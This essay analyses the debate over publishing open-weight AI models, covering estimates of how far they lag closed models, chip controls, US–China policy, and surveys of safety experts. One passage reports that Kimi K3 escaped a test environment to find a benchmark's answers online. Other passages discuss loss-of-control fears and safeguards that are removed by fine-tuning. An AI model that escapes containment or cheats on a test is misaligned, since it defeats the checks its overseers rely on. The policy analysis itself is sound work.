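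The list is good evidence that the two sides agree on what they need to find out, but weaker evidence that they agree on policy, because Casper and colleagues deliberately left governance out. They also say it is unclear whether anyone can build enough resistance into models to create a meaningful barrier to misuse. People who want to withhold weights could read that as a reason to wait, while those who want to publish them could read it as a reason to fund the research.

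### Who would accept a model without the ability

No developer can strictly prove that a model lacks an ability, because tests show only what the testers managed to get out of it, and a better attacker might get more. A more realistic standard is that restoring the ability should be harder than getting the same help some other way.

A developer who met that standard for pandemic viruses should satisfy people whose main objection is misuse of biology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a line based on expert virology, so a model that stayed below it after determined tampering would pass. Seger and her colleagues expected in 2023 that better safety methods might make some withheld models safe to publish later. Amodei would want more, since Anthropic asked in its statement for tests of hacking and alignment as well as biology.

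Mowshowitz thinks nothing can make a sufficiently capable open-weight model safe. He may be right about very advanced models. A model able to do original research in biology might work out the knowledge its developer had removed, much as a good scientist can move into a neighbouring field.

Toh and Jain would still keep some such models closed, on the separate ground that these act too independently. They rate autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it runs. A system at level 3, which works for long periods with authority to act in the outside world, would usually belong in their most restricted tier even if its other abilities were moderate. They would not let the public download the weights of any model in that tier.

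People who fear loss of control have a similar reason to doubt that filtering would help. The abilities that would turn Greenblatt against open weights are speeding up AI research and surviving without human help. AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics, which are what customers pay for, so developers are unlikely to filter them out. Moonshot's results suggest that filtering out only the dangerous uses would leave most of the ability intact.

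Their deeper worry is about what a model tends to do, which is where filtering has worked worst. Constantin reports that in August, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Removing virology from its training data would not have prevented that. Even if a developer trained a model never to behave this way, anyone with the weights could retrain it. To address this worry, a safeguard would have to preserve a model's aims when other people fine-tune it, and researchers cannot yet make even simple refusals survive fine-tuning.

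Alexander's position would hardly change either, because he expects the danger of takeover to come mainly from the leading companies' own models.

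## Whether withholding weights buys time when others publish

A developer that withholds a dangerous model delays attackers only until someone else publishes an equally capable one. The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts and what defenders do in the meantime.

### How researchers measure the lag

Raschka measures an open model's lag as the time between the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high and the day the open model's weights came out. By this count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag then grows each day after release. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model and was 93 days behind.

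The choice of test matters more. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, 8 months behind the best American models. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI estimates the ability of many models from their results, on a scale where a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. It then checks when the best closed models passed the new model's level. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, released in August 2025. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, would succeed about 93% of the time.

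On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the same model was only about 2 months behind. DeepSeek conceded a gap of 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates the gap at 2.2 months, using a general index from Artificial Analysis. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts it at 5 months on short hacking tasks.

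| Estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro | What it rests on | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's results | Benchmarks DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | A general index | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's paper, cited by CFR | The company's own judgement | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | Benchmarks in five fields, some of them private | About 8 months |

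Developers can tune a model for tests they know, and the answers to public tests can end up in its training data. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included two that developers could not have trained on. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on eight private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 for benchmarks in a way that made it worse at other tasks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the longer lag on private benchmarks also suggests that open models in general are less capable than their public scores indicate.

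The gap also tends to be larger on long tasks. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's July range of four to seven months comes from these two results, and is down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

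AISI gave each model the same limit on the amount of text it could process, so the comparison doesn't account for price. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. An attacker with many targets might not mind that DeepSeek is several months behind.

### The newest estimates

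In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. Most of the apparent increase since July comes from how Lee and Barry counted. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on their index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and they counted from those months to October. AISI counts from the closed model's release to the open model's. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, so a method like AISI's would give a lag of between four and five months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

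On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models an average of three months behind closed ones in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026. Mozilla got a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. In that data, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open model can.

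All these figures are consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which put the lag at less than one year. But a bank that needs six months to update its systems can manage with an eleven-month lag and not with a two-month lag. The lag isn't shrinking steadily towards zero. Dborin forecast in *Prediction* that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best open model three months behind.

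For decisions about dangerous models, the hacking estimates are more useful than the general ones, and four to seven months is a reasonable range. None of the estimates measures how much a model would help someone make a pathogen.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The model came third on Artificial Analysis' main index, behind Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the July article *Kimi K3*. The day after the launch, China's leader, Xi Jinping, gave a speech in Shanghai calling on countries to encourage open source.

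For eleven days, the public knew roughly how capable Kimi K3 was and when anyone would be able to download it. American officials were discussing how to discourage companies from using Chinese models. The White House had considered letting American companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. On 23 July, British and American testers reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking. Moonshot then published the weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reports.

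None of the American proposals would have stopped the release, because they applied to American users and hosts, and Moonshot is in Beijing. Other companies were also ready to publish. The weekend after the launch, Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed, announced open weights for a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

### Whether a country that restricts alone only disarms itself

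*Kimi K3* argues that American restrictions on open models would leave the country in an "asymmetric state", with Americans limited to closed models that refuse much security work while attackers abroad use Chinese models to probe American defences. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere.

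The first argument is convincing against a ban on using foreign models. A hospital in Ohio would obey the ban, but a criminal gang would not. The ban would also have prevented Hugging Face's staff from using the Chinese model they needed to investigate the break-in at their company.

This objection is weaker against a rule that stops American companies from publishing dangerous weights, since Americans could still download foreign models and use closed American ones. Stoica's objection that the rule would achieve nothing is more relevant, and Raschka's figures for 3 December allow a rough check of it.

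| Who keeps their strongest models closed | Best open model | Days behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-model companies only, as now | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 |
| All American developers | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 |
| All Chinese developers, but not American ones | Amazon Ergo | 177 |

The best American open model trails the best Chinese one by about three months, so on this measure a rule for American developers would not have delayed attackers at all. A rule for Chinese developers would have delayed attackers by 84 days, assuming Amazon could have built Ergo without help from Chinese open models.

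But the American companies at the frontier already withhold their weights. If Anthropic had published Claude Fable 5.1's weights on the day it launched, anyone could have downloaded a model of that level 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. An American rule would preserve that delay if one of those companies decided to publish. So Stoica is right about the American open models of late 2026, but a rule could still matter for the strongest closed models.

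### What defenders could do with a few months

*Kimi K3* also supports the opposite conclusion, that a delay of months is valuable. It calls the lag of open models a "natural buffer" and says it is very safe to give controlled access to the best models several months before similar open ones appear. It says publishing Mythos in July probably would not have done much harm, but predicts far more dangerous models later.

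During those months a software company could use a closed model to find and repair flaws in its own code. Its customers could install the updates, retire equipment that can no longer be updated, and limit what an intruder could reach from any one machine. AISI reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI.

Suppose a maker of hospital software needs two months to find and repair the flaws, and hospitals need four more to install the update. A seven-month lag would leave just enough time for both. With a lag of 64 days, the update would go out only a few days before attackers had the model, leaving almost every hospital exposed.

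Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to identify the flaws and built attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the number of Firefox users at more than 200 million.

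Defenders of open-source software could therefore make matters worse for a while if they published many fixes just before a strong open-weight model was released. They would do better to start early and shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

AISI has measured how long the window is, and Ament and colleagues have measured one way attackers can exploit slow updates. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the necessary work defenders finish before an equally capable open model comes out. The argument for preparation depends most on that figure. A government could measure it by tracking a sample of serious flaws from their discovery until hospitals, banks and power companies install the fixes.

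Any time gained could also be wasted. *Kimi K3* warns that heavy regulation of open models could convince people that they no longer need to prepare, even though it would have delayed the danger only slightly.

### Chips and distillation

Chip export controls could lengthen the lag by making it harder for Chinese companies to train strong models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Chip controls also take effect before there are any weights to publish.

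Moonshot nevertheless got within about three months of the frontier. It partly made up for the chip shortage with better methods, which it says gave Kimi K3 about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2. *Kimi K3* adds that Chinese companies had few customers to serve until recently, so they could use more of their chips for training, and that some reportedly get around the controls. With more chips, the companies might have caught up completely, so their progress doesn't show that the controls failed.

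Chip controls may also encourage Chinese companies to publish their weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that a company short of chips struggles to serve customers while it trains its next model, but that open release still brings it attention, investment and talent. Moonshot turned away subscribers in July. If it had had enough chips to serve them all, it would have had more reason to keep Kimi K3's weights private. Chip controls could therefore delay Chinese models but also make them more likely to be open.

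Another shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A company that sells access to a closed model can block accounts that request answers in bulk, or show less of the model's reasoning. Neither measure would stop a patient competitor with many accounts, but both would make copying harder.

Observers disagree about how much distillation has helped. *Kimi K3* concludes that it contributed relatively little, if anything, to Moonshot's model. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than its general scores would predict. That is plausible, because closed models refuse many hacking requests, leaving few answers to copy. If The Decoder is right, stopping distillation would slow open models' general progress more than their progress in hacking. GLM-5.3 became good at hacking through practice in controlled environments,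 which wouldn't have required other models' answers.

### What China might agree to

The Chinese government can stop Moonshot or Z.AI from publishing, which no American law can do. Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, but he rejects the idea that Xi's speech settled the matter. The speech's first point was openness, but its second was risk awareness and keeping AI controllable, and Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and controllable AI and has not decided how to balance them.

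Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop open releases, because the state already watches Chinese networks closely and the largest models need hardware worth millions of dollars. He finds it more plausible that officials would act if open models threatened China's own computer systems. Such a threat would give China and the United States a shared reason to test models for hacking ability before release, in addition to the fear of a pandemic that Amodei relies on.

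In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft rules would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already made public, including through open-source releases, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim.

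Under the exemption, the draft would not affect Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public. Simpler licensing suggests that Beijing wants most future models to be released too. But if developers needed any kind of licence to publish a restricted model's weights, officials could ask for test results first and refuse a dangerous release. They could also use licensing for commercial or military purposes, by keeping China's best models from its rivals.

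Chinese specialists also differ on openness. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from a Chinese safety organisation and the maker of GLM-5.3, would suspend the release of a model that crossed a red line. Many Chinese companies still publish their models to attract users, whatever they think of the risks. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, discussed whether open models can be global public goods and what new governance they need as they become more powerful. A foreign government that treats China as wholly committed to open release would overlook people there who might support a limit.

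Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI safety when they met in late September, according to Hall. An agreement not to publish models above a set level of danger would be easier to check than many arms agreements in one respect, because a company can't publish weights in secret. Agreeing on who tests a model beforehand would be harder. Each side would worry about showing its best models to the other, and that the other would pass its own companies' models too easily. The two countries could begin with a shared set of tests that each runs at home, as Britain and the United States did jointly for Kimi K3.

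### When a restriction would reduce total risk

A restriction buys time only if it delays when anyone first publishes a model with a dangerous ability. If it applies only to developers whose models are less capable than the best open models, it deprives the public of useful models without delaying attackers. A restriction should also leave defenders free to use whatever attackers already have.

The value of a delay depends on how long the defences take. Suppose they will be ready 12 months after a closed model first gains a given ability. If someone publishes an equally capable model after 3 months, people are exposed for 9 months. If a restriction delays publication until month 6, they are exposed for 6 months, a third less. This is roughly the situation with hacking, provided that defenders get the closed model early and work quickly.

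If the defences take five years, as they might against a pandemic virus, the same restriction shortens the exposure from 57 months to 54. Those three months could still matter a great deal, since one pandemic can kill millions, but most of the risk would remain. A country acting alone would need a lead of years to prepare for biological threats, and open models are now only months behind. Withholding weights would protect people for long enough only if every developer able to build such a model, in China as well as the United States, agreed to do it.

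## How widely each view is held among safety experts

Nobody knows how many safety experts hold each of these views today. Only one survey of safety experts seems to have included a direct question about open release, and it took place in spring 2023, before Llama 2 came out. Open letters are more recent, but most of the people and companies that signed them don't work on AI safety. Most AI safety organisations have said little about the issue in public.

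### The 2023 survey

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) on what the leading AI companies should do. GovAI invited 92 specialists and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May 2023. One of the survey's 50 statements was that companies should not open-source "powerful" models unless they could show that doing so was "sufficiently safe".

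| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 29 | 56.9% |
| Somewhat agree | 14 | 27.5% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 1 | 2.0% |
| Somewhat disagree | 6 | 11.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 2.0% |
| Don't know | 0 | 0% |

The share who agreed, 84.3%, was close to the average of 85.2% across all 50 statements. But 13.7% disagreed, about three times the average and tied for the third-highest share. The two statements with higher shares of disagreement were optional, and fewer people answered them. No more than seven people disagreed with any statement.

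Only one of 51 respondents was neutral or didn't know when asked about open release, compared with 17 of 38 on whether companies should notify each other before releasing a powerful model. Most of these specialists apparently already had an opinion on open release in 2023, and a small minority rejected even a conditional limit.

Respondents from AI companies, who may have a commercial reason to prefer closed models, supported the limit slightly less than the others did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the 25 company staff averaged 1.24, compared with 1.36 for the 11 academics and 1.27 for the 11 people from think tanks and non-profits. The last two groups are small enough that the survey could have missed a moderate difference, but the averages give no sign that commercial interest produced the result.

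### What the statement leaves open

Almost every important word in the statement is vague. It doesn't define "powerful", and a model that seemed powerful in May 2023 would be unremarkable now. "Open-source" might mean publishing the weights alone or the code and data as well. The statement also doesn't specify how safe is "sufficiently" safe, or whether a company has to convince only itself or also an outside auditor or a government.

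People who disagree about nearly every release could therefore give the same answer. Mowshowitz could agree with the statement because he thinks nobody can make a sufficiently capable open-weight model safe, so none would qualify. A supporter of openness could agree because a model that adds little marginal risk seems safe enough to publish. The two might still disagree about whether Kimi K3 should be released. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss met the condition if a company's own tests count as a demonstration, but not if an independent body had to accept them.

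Support for particular ways of releasing models was a little weaker than support for safety restrictions overall, and Schuett and colleagues suspected this was because their statements were general. In the paper, they changed the label of the open-sourcing item from "No open-sourcing" to "No unsafe open-sourcing" to avoid misunderstanding. The statements also gave no dates, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next year and others of a time much closer to human-level AI.

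Of the 51 respondents, 43 put the burden of proof on the developer to show that publishing is safe, rather than on critics to show that it is dangerous. But the statement was about what companies should do, not what the law should require, so someone could agree with it and still oppose legislation.

### The sampling problem

In 2025, two anonymous reviewers evaluated the survey for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. Both rated it highly, according to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025), but *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"* quotes several criticisms they made. One reviewer thought the sample might over-represent people who already favoured strict safety rules, and pointed out that more than 40% of respondents worked at AI companies. The same reviewer complained that the survey measured agreement in principle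 without making respondents face trade-offs, such as whether they would still want outside audits if these significantly delayed a product. The other reviewer objected that some statements came from the companies' own practices, so it was unsurprising that company staff endorsed them.

A sample of safety-minded people is less of a flaw here, since this section is about what safety experts think. A bigger problem is that Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite and, as they acknowledged, probably favoured experts they already knew. GovAI works on policy, so its contacts may be more comfortable with rules than, for example, interpretability researchers who depend on downloaded weights. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, one worked at Hugging Face and none at Meta or EleutherAI. The other 18 respondents are anonymous.

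The 84% is the opinion of the 51 people who replied and may not hold for the whole field. Support for the statement among everyone invited could range from 47%, if all 41 people who didn't reply would have disagreed, to 91%, if all of them would have agreed, though neither extreme is likely.

The complaint about trade-offs is particularly relevant to open weights. The statement includes none of the downsides of withholding a model, such as lost safety research or more power for a few companies. Respondents who cared a great deal about those downsides could still agree, because nothing in the question reminded them to consider them.

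### What later surveys asked

No later survey of safety researchers appears to have asked directly about publishing weights. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways of reducing risk. About 38% of them worked on AI safety, and the rest on subjects such as biological weapons, elections and discrimination. None of the measures was simply to withhold weights. One was to release powerful models in stages, with developers required to offer a model through an interface before open-sourcing it. Someone who supported this might still want every model published after a trial period.

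Another measure was for an outside body to set risk or capability thresholds at which a company would have to halt development or deployment immediately. Between 51% and 78% of the experts thought this would be effective, depending on the type of risk. This shows some support for thresholds, but Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and competently supervised. Much of the dispute about open weights is over whether anyone could meet those conditions.

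*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on nine statements about AI risk, none of which concerned open weights. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers.

A much larger survey did ask about openness, but its respondents were AI researchers in general. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed replies from 4,260 researchers, given in June and July 2024. Most wanted advanced AI models to be open source, a term deliberately left undefined in the survey. Only about 3% named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI.

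This does not show what safety experts think. In Field's survey, academics were on average close to neutral on the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while the few safety researchers clearly disagreed with it. Groups that differ that much about the danger may well differ about releasing the weights.

The result doesn't contradict the GovAI survey either. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether advanced models should be open source, with no condition about safety, while Schuett and colleagues asked whether companies should hold back a model until they could show it was safe. A researcher who wants most models published, but only after testing, could agree with both statements. We can't tell how much of the apparent difference comes from who was surveyed and how much from how the questions were worded.

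O'Donovan and colleagues may already have the data for a better answer. Of the 3,718 people who described their main worry, three per cent named catastrophe. That is more than 100 people, twice as many as answered the GovAI survey. Comparing their answers to the open-source question with everyone else's would give a rough idea of whether people who fear catastrophe are more likely to oppose openness.

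A new survey could do better by describing a particular model, such as one whose safeguards can be removed in a day and which helps novices with some steps of making a virus, when a slightly weaker model is already free to download. Respondents could then say whether the developer should publish the weights, who should decide, and whether their answer would change if no similar model were available. Asking whether safety organisations should campaign against the release would identify respondents who think it harmful but not worth campaigning against.

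### The 2023 statement on safety and openness

In October 2023, nearly six months after the GovAI survey, supporters of openness published Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its page now shows 1,821 signatures. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said this was also true of closed technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight control by companies can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

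Some of the signatories have worked on AI risk for years. They include Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI; Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who later helped write the main paper on marginal risk; the security expert Bruce Schneier; and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, also signed, but according to Field he puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero. At least seven of the 82 people named on the page worked for Meta, Mistral or Hugging Face, all of which publish or host open models.

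The Mozilla statement shows that some people who study AI's harms think openness helps with safety. It can't show what share of them do, because nobody knows how many people saw it and decided against signing. Schuett and colleagues, by contrast, knew that 41 of the 92 people they asked had not answered.

Signing Mozilla's statement also committed people to very little. The signatories said they had different views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI, and the statement sets no level of danger at which a developer should stop releasing models openly. A person could have agreed with the GovAI statement in May and signed Mozilla's in October without changing their mind.

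### The companies' letter of July 2026

Companies and industry groups, instead of individuals, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Nvidia published on 24 July 2026. Nvidia's copy lists 25 signatories. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 by the next day, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* gave 235 in early August. Microsoft put the number at more than 270 on 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

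The trade letter's signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought openness might be one of the most important paths to safety, because more people could find and fix a model's weaknesses, and because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

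That last phrase conflicts with what most of the GovAI respondents said. It would require evidence of harm before anyone restricts a model, while the 2023 statement would require evidence of safety before anyone publishes one. Hacking is also the only danger the letter discusses in detail, and it is the one where the case for helping defenders is strongest. The letter doesn't mention pandemics or loss of control, the two dangers that most worry safety experts.

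Nearly all the signatories stand to gain from open models. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that runs them, Hugging Face hosts them, and many smaller companies build products on them. That interest doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it means the 270 signatures are not independent judgements about safety. None of the first 25 signatories was an organisation that works mainly on catastrophic AI risk.

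Even the companies' intentions are hard to infer from the list of signatories. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, although they mostly sell closed models. OpenAI could support everyone's right to publish weights without ever publishing those of its best model. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* identifies Anthropic as the only frontier developer that refused to sign, though Amodei replied that he also opposed a ban.

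A company's signature is also weak evidence of what its staff think. Four days after the letter came out, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, petitioned the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. The petition wasn't against open weights, and an employee could support both documents without contradiction. But it suggests that many people inside the companies are more worried about AI than you would guess from the letter their employers signed.

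### The silence of safety organisations

Some supporters of open weights suspected that AI safety groups were behind the talk of a ban. Scott Alexander, who belongs to the AI safety community, replied in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most safety organisations had "remained quietly neutral" and that he knew of none that made opposing open weights a centrepiece of its activism. He said a few had proposed policies that would rule out open weights, but only as collateral damage. He admitted he was not fully up to date and asked readers to tell him of exceptions. His account is an informed impression, and nobody appears to have made a systematic count.

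Several organisations have published work that supports restricting the release of some models. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Concordia AI helped write a framework under which a developer would suspend the release of a model that crossed a red line. The director of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote a proposal for an international agreement against publishing models with expert skill in virology, although he may not have been speaking for the organisation.

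These reports are written for specialists, though, and a group can publish one without lobbying for it. Alexander seems to be right that the groups were neutral in their public campaigning, but wrong if he meant that they had no position. He also could not find anyone who admitted to leading the side against open weights. There was no rival letter to compare, so the long list of signatures in favour of openness mostly shows which side had organised.

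Some silent organisations may be following Greenblatt's advice not to campaign, given in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, or saving their influence for other causes, as Alexander recommends. Others may have staff on both sides, or may not have thought much about the subject. Stephen Casper, who researches safeguards for open-weight models, seemed to suspect neglect when he said in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk for the safety organisation FAR.AI, that the safety community might need to "step up" to manage the models' risks.

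Outsiders can't tell an organisation that follows Greenblatt's advice from one that is undecided, but the two could act very differently once open models become more dangerous. An organisation that follows Greenblatt's reasoning would at some point oppose publishing, while one that agreed with Alexander would wait for a serious attack.

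## Whether the split follows the pause, conditional-scaling and national-lead camps

If the split over open weights follows the larger one over AI development, an expert's camp should help predict their view on open weights. Presumably, the pause camp would keep strong models closed, the conditional-scaling camp would publish the weights of any model that passes the tests, and the national-lead camp would keep the country's best models from rivals.

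One exception doesn't refute a guess based on someone's camp, because most of a camp can agree while one member doesn't. But the guess has to be more accurate than one made without knowing the camp. In GovAI's 2023 survey, 84% of respondents agreed that companies should show a powerful model is safe before publishing it. If that share were the same in every camp, you could guess most people's answers correctly, but knowing their camp wouldn't improve your guesses.

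### What pause campaigners ask for

On 29 September 2023, about ten weeks after Meta released Llama 2, protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco office. Their organiser, Holly Elmore, was soon running the American side of the PauseAI movement, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (Elmore, 2023) called on Meta to stop releasing weights, take AI risks seriously and take responsibility for the harm its models cause. Elmore singled out Meta because, unlike the other leading companies, it planned to keep publishing its weights, according to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023).

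Elmore called Meta's existing models "fundamentally unsafe", which went further than Seger and colleagues did at about the same time. But Elmore also worried about the more capable models Meta would publish next, and the two positions on those models are close.

Keeping weights closed was a goal in itself for the protest at Meta, but it does not seem to be one for PauseAI as an organisation. PauseAI's website lists that protest as "not officially PauseAI". The list has 14 past protests, nearly all from 2023, and the only companies it names as locations are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, none of which published the weights of its best models.

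In February 2026 more than 300 people marched through London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. They demanded that the chief executives publicly support a pause in developing advanced AI, as a first step towards binding international rules (PauseAI, 2026). They made the same demand of Meta, which had become known for its open-weight models, as of OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed ones.

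Other groups in the camp also concentrate on training. In 2023 ControlAI, a campaign group in London, wanted an international safety organisation and strict limits on scaling AI, according to the Campaign for AI Safety. Such limits would apply to a model whether or not its developer meant to publish it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI takeover for about two decades, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips to check compliance, and stop research that leads towards superintelligence.

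### Whether a halt would require closed weights

If governments enforced a complete halt, nobody would have a new frontier model to publish, and most of the dispute over open weights would disappear. Experts could still disagree about models trained before the halt.

A pause campaigner has a practical reason to want strong base models kept closed. As GLM-5.3 showed, further training alone can make a published model much better at hacking. A group outside a pause agreement could do something similar with any strong base model it had downloaded, using far fewer chips than training one from scratch would take. Inspectors looking for very large training runs might miss this, so they would have to monitor smaller clusters too.

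Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that when Hendrycks called for a pause in frontier training at a conference in November 2026, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak's objection becomes stronger as the models already in circulation become more capable, because a government would have to monitor more private computing.

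Pause supporters also have a reason to want more access to models. A halt is supposed to give researchers time to make AI safe, and outsiders could use that time better if they had the strongest models to work on. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks six months of alignment research with models at the level of July 2026 would make the world vastly safer. But roon opposes open-source AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and isn't arguing for open weights here. White-box access might be enough for this research anyway.

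People who want a halt but don't expect one soon differ on what to do in the meantime. danielms, who has a commercial interest in open weights, wants governments to stop frontier development and leave open weights alone. These two positions are consistent, because if the danger comes from the companies with the most chips, closing everyone else's weights doesn't reduce it. Greenblatt and Alexander also advise against campaigning on open weights, but they don't start from a demand for a halt.

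Most of the pause camp's opposition to open weights seems to follow from its opposition to building the models at all. Pause supporters can reasonably draw that inference, but danielms shows that not all of them do.

### The conditional-scaling companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies that call for stronger safeguards as their models' measured abilities increase. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google signed the technology companies' letter in favour of open weights, but Anthropic refused.

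In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei agreed with much of the letter, accepting that open weights widen access to AI, help competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted tests to settle the question. The companies disagree about facts here, though they take the same general approach to AI development.

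OpenAI used its approach to publish gpt-oss in August 2025, after worst-case tests whose results allowed the release under its own rules. Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) reports that this was the company's first open-weight release since 2020 and connects the decision to the flood of Chinese models that followed DeepSeek's success, so competition was probably OpenAI's reason for publishing.

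The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic are closer than their signatures suggest. Shortly after OpenAI signed, Altman told reporters in Congress that open source was an "important part of the ecosystem", but that he was open to the right version of mandatory testing before deployment (Mowshowitz reproduces a reporter's notes). Amodei wants mandatory testing. Both men could in principle accept a law under which developers publish models that pass and hold back models that fail, though they might disagree about the pass mark.

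Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models and keeps its main Gemini models closed. Pilar Manchón, a senior engineering director there, described the reasoning at a 2023 meeting recorded in the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Summit 2023*. She said Google supported open software and released many models, but had to weigh the benefits and drawbacks before opening some completely. Google could hold that view and sign the July letter because its signatories did not promise to publish anything.

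Employees may also disagree with what their company signs. In the same month that roon's employer signed, roon argued that it is inconsistent to expect AGI and favour open source.

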